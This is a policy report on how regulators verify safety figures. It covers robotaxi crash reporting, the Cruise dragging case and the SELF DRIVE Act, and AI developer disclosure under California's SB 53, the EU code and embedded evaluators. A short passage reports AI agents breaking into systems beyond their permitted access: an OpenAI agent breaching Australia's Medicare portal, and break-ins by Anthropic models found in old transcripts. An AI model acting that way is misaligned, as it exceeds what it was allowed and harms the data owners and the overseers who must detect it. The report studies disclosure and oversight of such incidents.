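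## Can regulators check the figures they are given?

To check a failure rate, a regulator needs the number of failures, the denominator and the company's method of counting. It also needs a way to verify this information, such as access to the company's records, staff or AI system. Few current rules provide all of this, and much of what outsiders know comes from companies that chose to publish it.

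### Crashes without miles

US regulators learn about crashes involving driverless cars mainly through the Standing General Order. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency had few sources of prompt crash reports before 2021, and those sources were generally inconsistent across manufacturers. The order now requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if automated driving was on during the crash or within the 30 seconds before it.

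A company has five days to report a crash in which somebody dies or goes to hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs towing, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist is hit. Reports of less serious crashes are due the following month. For driver-assistance systems, companies report only the serious crashes, and towing alone doesn't make a crash reportable.

An amendment that took effect in June 2025 narrowed the less serious category. If another driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does $800 of damage, the company no longer has to report it. It still has to if the robotaxi hit the other car, or if no other vehicle was involved. NHTSA had found that it was less likely to be able to act on reports of minor bumps. But because of the change, a company's count could have fallen in the summer of 2025 without any improvement in its driving. In *Transportation Department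 Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version dropped some reports and did little about companies that underreport.

In other ways, the order is broad. A news story or a lawsuit is enough for the reporting deadline to start running, even if the company disputes the claims. A crash also counts if the car allegedly contributed to it without touching anything, which is why Waymo had to report the one near the Golden Gate Bridge.

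However, the order doesn't require companies to report mileage or fleet size, so nobody can calculate a company's crash rate from the federal data alone. Among US robotaxi companies, only Waymo regularly volunteers its driverless mileage, and the insurance institute's study depended on it. Tesla gave a one-off total of 380,000 unsupervised miles, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for Waymo's competitors.

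NHTSA could have added mileage to the crash reports in 2026, when it had to ask the White House budget office for permission to keep collecting them for another three years. It received fourteen comments on the plan, most of them supportive. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, for example, called mandatory reporting essential. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its reply to the comments, NHTSA declined to add mileage. It said the order requiring the reports was an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between companies. It also said it could ask for mileage once it was investigating a company.

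The agency also cited the burden on companies, which is a weak argument here. It estimates that the industry spends 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, at about two hours per report. If a mileage report also took two hours, quarterly reports from the 67 companies that NHTSA expects to report automated-driving crashes would add 536 hours a year, or less than 3%. Mileage would be harder to collect for driver-assistance systems, because many privately owned cars can't send that data to their makers.

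The early-warning argument is better. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a robotaxi company operating in Texas, after reviewing crash footage and Avride's own reports under the order. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), the crashes had a common pattern in which the cars handled lane changes badly or failed to respond to vehicles and obstacles ahead. An investigator can spot that pattern without knowing how far the fleet has driven, but needs the mileage to decide whether the fleet as a whole is safe enough.

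NHTSA also rejected requests for independent verification, saying it would slow reporting. Instead, the agency compares companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints from the public. This should catch many unreported crashes, but it is less likely to reveal misleading descriptions of reported ones. Honest reporting can also make a company look worse if its cars transmit detailed data, because it learns of nearly every crash, while a manufacturer whose cars transmit little may never hear about some of them.

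### What Tesla keeps confidential

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three of the fields that NHTSA would otherwise publish: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA keeps the information secret until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Tesla claims confidentiality for almost all its narratives. NHTSA's investigators can still read them, but the agency says it can't release confidential information to anyone else, including state governments. Texas officials therefore can't get Tesla's account of a crash in Austin from NHTSA.

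Tesla went further in the autumn of 2026. NHTSA had sent it 21 questions, to be answered under oath, about how it had certified the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answer was a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential. One question was how the car met a standard that requires a foot control for the brakes. Tesla may have trade secrets in its braking software, but it seems unlikely that every line of its answer to that question is a trade secret.

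### California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing automated cars in the state to report each year how many miles they had driven and how often they had "disengaged" the system, because it failed or because the safety driver had to take over to keep the car safe. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

The rankings were a poor guide to safety. Each company decided for itself whether a takeover had been necessary for safety, often by simulating what the car would have done next. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the testing more dangerous. A company that sought out difficult streets to learn from them would look worse. The reports also covered only testing, so they excluded driverless services already open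 to the public. Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California for several years because it classed its software as driver assistance.

These reports listed failures and miles but followed no consistent method, and the miles made the results look more comparable than they were. California's rewritten rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first proposed in April 2025, replace disengagements with more specific events, such as system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. A stuck car is easier to define than a necessary takeover, and crash rates don't include such failures. Companies testing in the state must also report, within ten days, any collision that causes damage or injury. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which gives the state a record of some failures that doesn't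 come from the company.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's public statements left out the dragging. The company met regulators the next day and played them a video of the crash. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing all of it. Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, apparently intending the video to show it. The law firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them.

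The California DMV said it learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were a danger to the public and that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise soon recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for omitting the dragging from its reports under the Standing General Order. That year it also admitted that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

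Dragging the pedestrian did not change Cruise's crash rate, because the collision counted as one injury crash over the same number of miles either way. The dragging mattered because it revealed a defect that could recur after any similar collision. A regulator with accurate crash and mileage figures could still have missed that defect and left the cars on the road.

A crash report would reveal such a defect only in its narrative, one of the fields companies can ask NHTSA to keep confidential. The DMV also found out because another agency talked to it. If a company in a similar position claimed confidentiality today, NHTSA could not, under its reading of the law, pass on that part of the report.

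### The SELF DRIVE Act

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress in February, would supply some of the missing information. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles. It would replace the Standing General Order for these vehicles with a national data repository.

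| | Standing General Order | SELF DRIVE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious crashes | within 5 days of notice | within 30 days of the crash or 10 days of notice, whichever is later |
| Less serious crashes | monthly | not covered |
| Mileage | not required | quarterly, for five years |
| Safety case | not required | required, but shown to NHTSA only on request |
| State rules on reporting the serious crashes | allowed | barred unless identical |

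The mileage reports would let anyone calculate a rough crash rate for each company. But under the bill, companies would have to report only their total miles with automated driving on and how many of those were in paid service, without breaking them down by city or by whether a safety driver was present. A fleet with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles would be 23% below Waymo's human benchmark for Phoenix but 78% below the one for San Francisco, so a national total could support very different conclusions. The requirement would also end just when driverless cars might be becoming common.

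Each version of a driving system would need a safety case, a structured argument that the version is acceptably safe. The company itself would certify that it had completed one. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called this "problematic" because companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases. Defenders can point out that carmakers already certify that their own cars meet federal standards, and that NHTSA could demand any safety case. Reading one for every software update might also overwhelm the agency.

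But NHTSA would have to know which safety case to ask for, and it would often find out from a crash. The bill would also stop states from banning a company's vehicles once the company had developed a safety case that covered the required topics, even if no official had read it. A reasonable compromise would be for NHTSA to receive every safety case and examine a random sample.

The bill has stalled. A House subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. The vote split along party lines, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who wrote the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill. In May the full House Energy and Commerce Committee sent 16 bills to the House, but this one is not on the list in its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

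In June, Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) wrote in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the committee still had no bipartisan agreement, but that its leaders hoped to add the bill to a large transportation package. By then, a separate committee had voted 62 to 2 for a version of that package requiring safety cases for driverless trucks. Congress then extended the existing transportation programmes until 11 December, as Obando (2026) reports in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*. After the November elections, Davis (2026) discussed a long-term bill for the following year in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*. If the SELF DRIVE Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, somebody will have to introduce it again.

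NHTSA also plans to turn the Standing General Order into a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to require companies to report mileage. In June it abandoned AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech reports that industry comments had suggested few companies would join, while safety advocates had wanted more of it to be mandatory.

### What AI developers have to disclose

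Two sets of rules now cover the most advanced general-purpose models. Most of the requirements in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
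| What the authorities receive | summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, including for models used only inside the company | a detailed report on each model, with the reasons why its risk is acceptable |
| What the public receives | a report on each new model, with a summary of the risk assessment | a summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
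| Outside evaluators | optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them | required, with exceptions |

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require developers to report how often a model fails in use. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing a summary that rates the risk "low" and describes its tests, without revealing how many requests the model handles or how often it fails. The EU's AI Office can learn much more about how the developer assessed the risk, and the European Commission can obtain access to a model and evaluate it. California's legislators considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but removed the requirement before passing the bill.

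SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is more informative than Tesla's one-sentence answer because readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary, so the public may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company's model was involved.

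### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

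SB 53 probably would not have required a report of the break-in, even to California, because its effects were minor. The law covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. By comparison, a robotaxi company has to tell NHTSA if its car scrapes a wall. Even if the break-in had qualified, the report would have gone to a California office that has no duty to inform the Australian government.

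Deadlines like California's also start only when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching old transcripts. A developer that monitors its agents badly will therefore have fewer incidents to report, and may look safer than one that searches carefully. Car companies have a similar incentive, but drivers usually notice a crash, while the only evidence of an agent's intrusion may be a line in a log.

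### Evaluators inside the companies

Late in 2026, the two largest American developers of AI models gave outsiders more access than any law requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

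OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which also test AI models, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each investigates an agreed set of questions. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms seem better for finding problems that nobody thought to ask about, since people with staff-like access can come across a badly worded survey or a missing filter by chance. OpenAI's arrangement brings in a wider range of expertise, and four organisations are less likely than one to overlook the same problem. But agreeing the scope with evaluators gives OpenAI some influence over what they look for. Because METR works with both companies, it may notice when one has a safeguard that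 the other lacks.

How much the redactions matter depends on what they remove. A report may still support its conclusion without the details of a security system, but readers can't check a failure rate if the number of test runs is blacked out. An evaluator can help by stating whether the missing material would change a reader's view of the risk. Delays matter most around a release, because a report that arrives two months after it can't inform the decision to launch.

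METR's staff are less independent than the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Anthropic likens the two. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them if it dislikes their findings. METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, which could make it reluctant to publish something very damaging, although its blunt review of the February risk report suggests otherwise. These agreements also don't give regulators any access of their own.

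### How much should be public?

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of an attack that works against a model's safeguards could help people repeat it. Instructions for getting round a bioweapons filter, for example, should clearly be withheld. But this reason doesn't usually justify hiding an attack's success rate. Anthropic already publishes success rates for prompt injection without publishing every successful prompt.

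Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding basic safety data. A competitor would learn much less from an account of a crash on a public street, in front of witnesses and often police, than it might from a robotaxi company's sensor logs or future routes. Waymo publishes its mileage and lets people read its crash narratives, and has remained the largest robotaxi company in the US.

Companies may also fear that their figures will be misread. The company with the most robotaxis will usually have the most crashes, and a newspaper can easily rank it as the most dangerous. Companies that expect this may look less hard for their own failures. Such a ranking is misleading because it leaves out mileage, so publishing the mileage too would help. Context can't prevent every misreading, but if a company withholds its figures, readers have only its own summary, which can also mislead them.

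One option is to tell regulators more than the public. Aviation has long done this for mistakes that don't lead to a crash. Pilots and controllers in the US can report them in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally won't use the reports to punish the people who file them. Without that protection, many of these mistakes would go unreported. A similar system could work for near misses by AI agents, which developers often have no legal duty to report.

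Confidential disclosure works only if the regulator has the staff and expertise to use what it receives. The public also has to trust a regulator whose evidence it can't see, and other authorities may need the same information. California's DMV needed the Cruise video as much as NHTSA did, and Australia needed to know about its own portal. For robotaxis, there seems to be a strong case for publishing crash counts, mileage and a short narrative, and giving sensor data and software details only to regulators. For AI models, the public version could include failure counts, denominators and test methods. Working attacks and details of defences would go only to officials and evaluators who can keep them secure.
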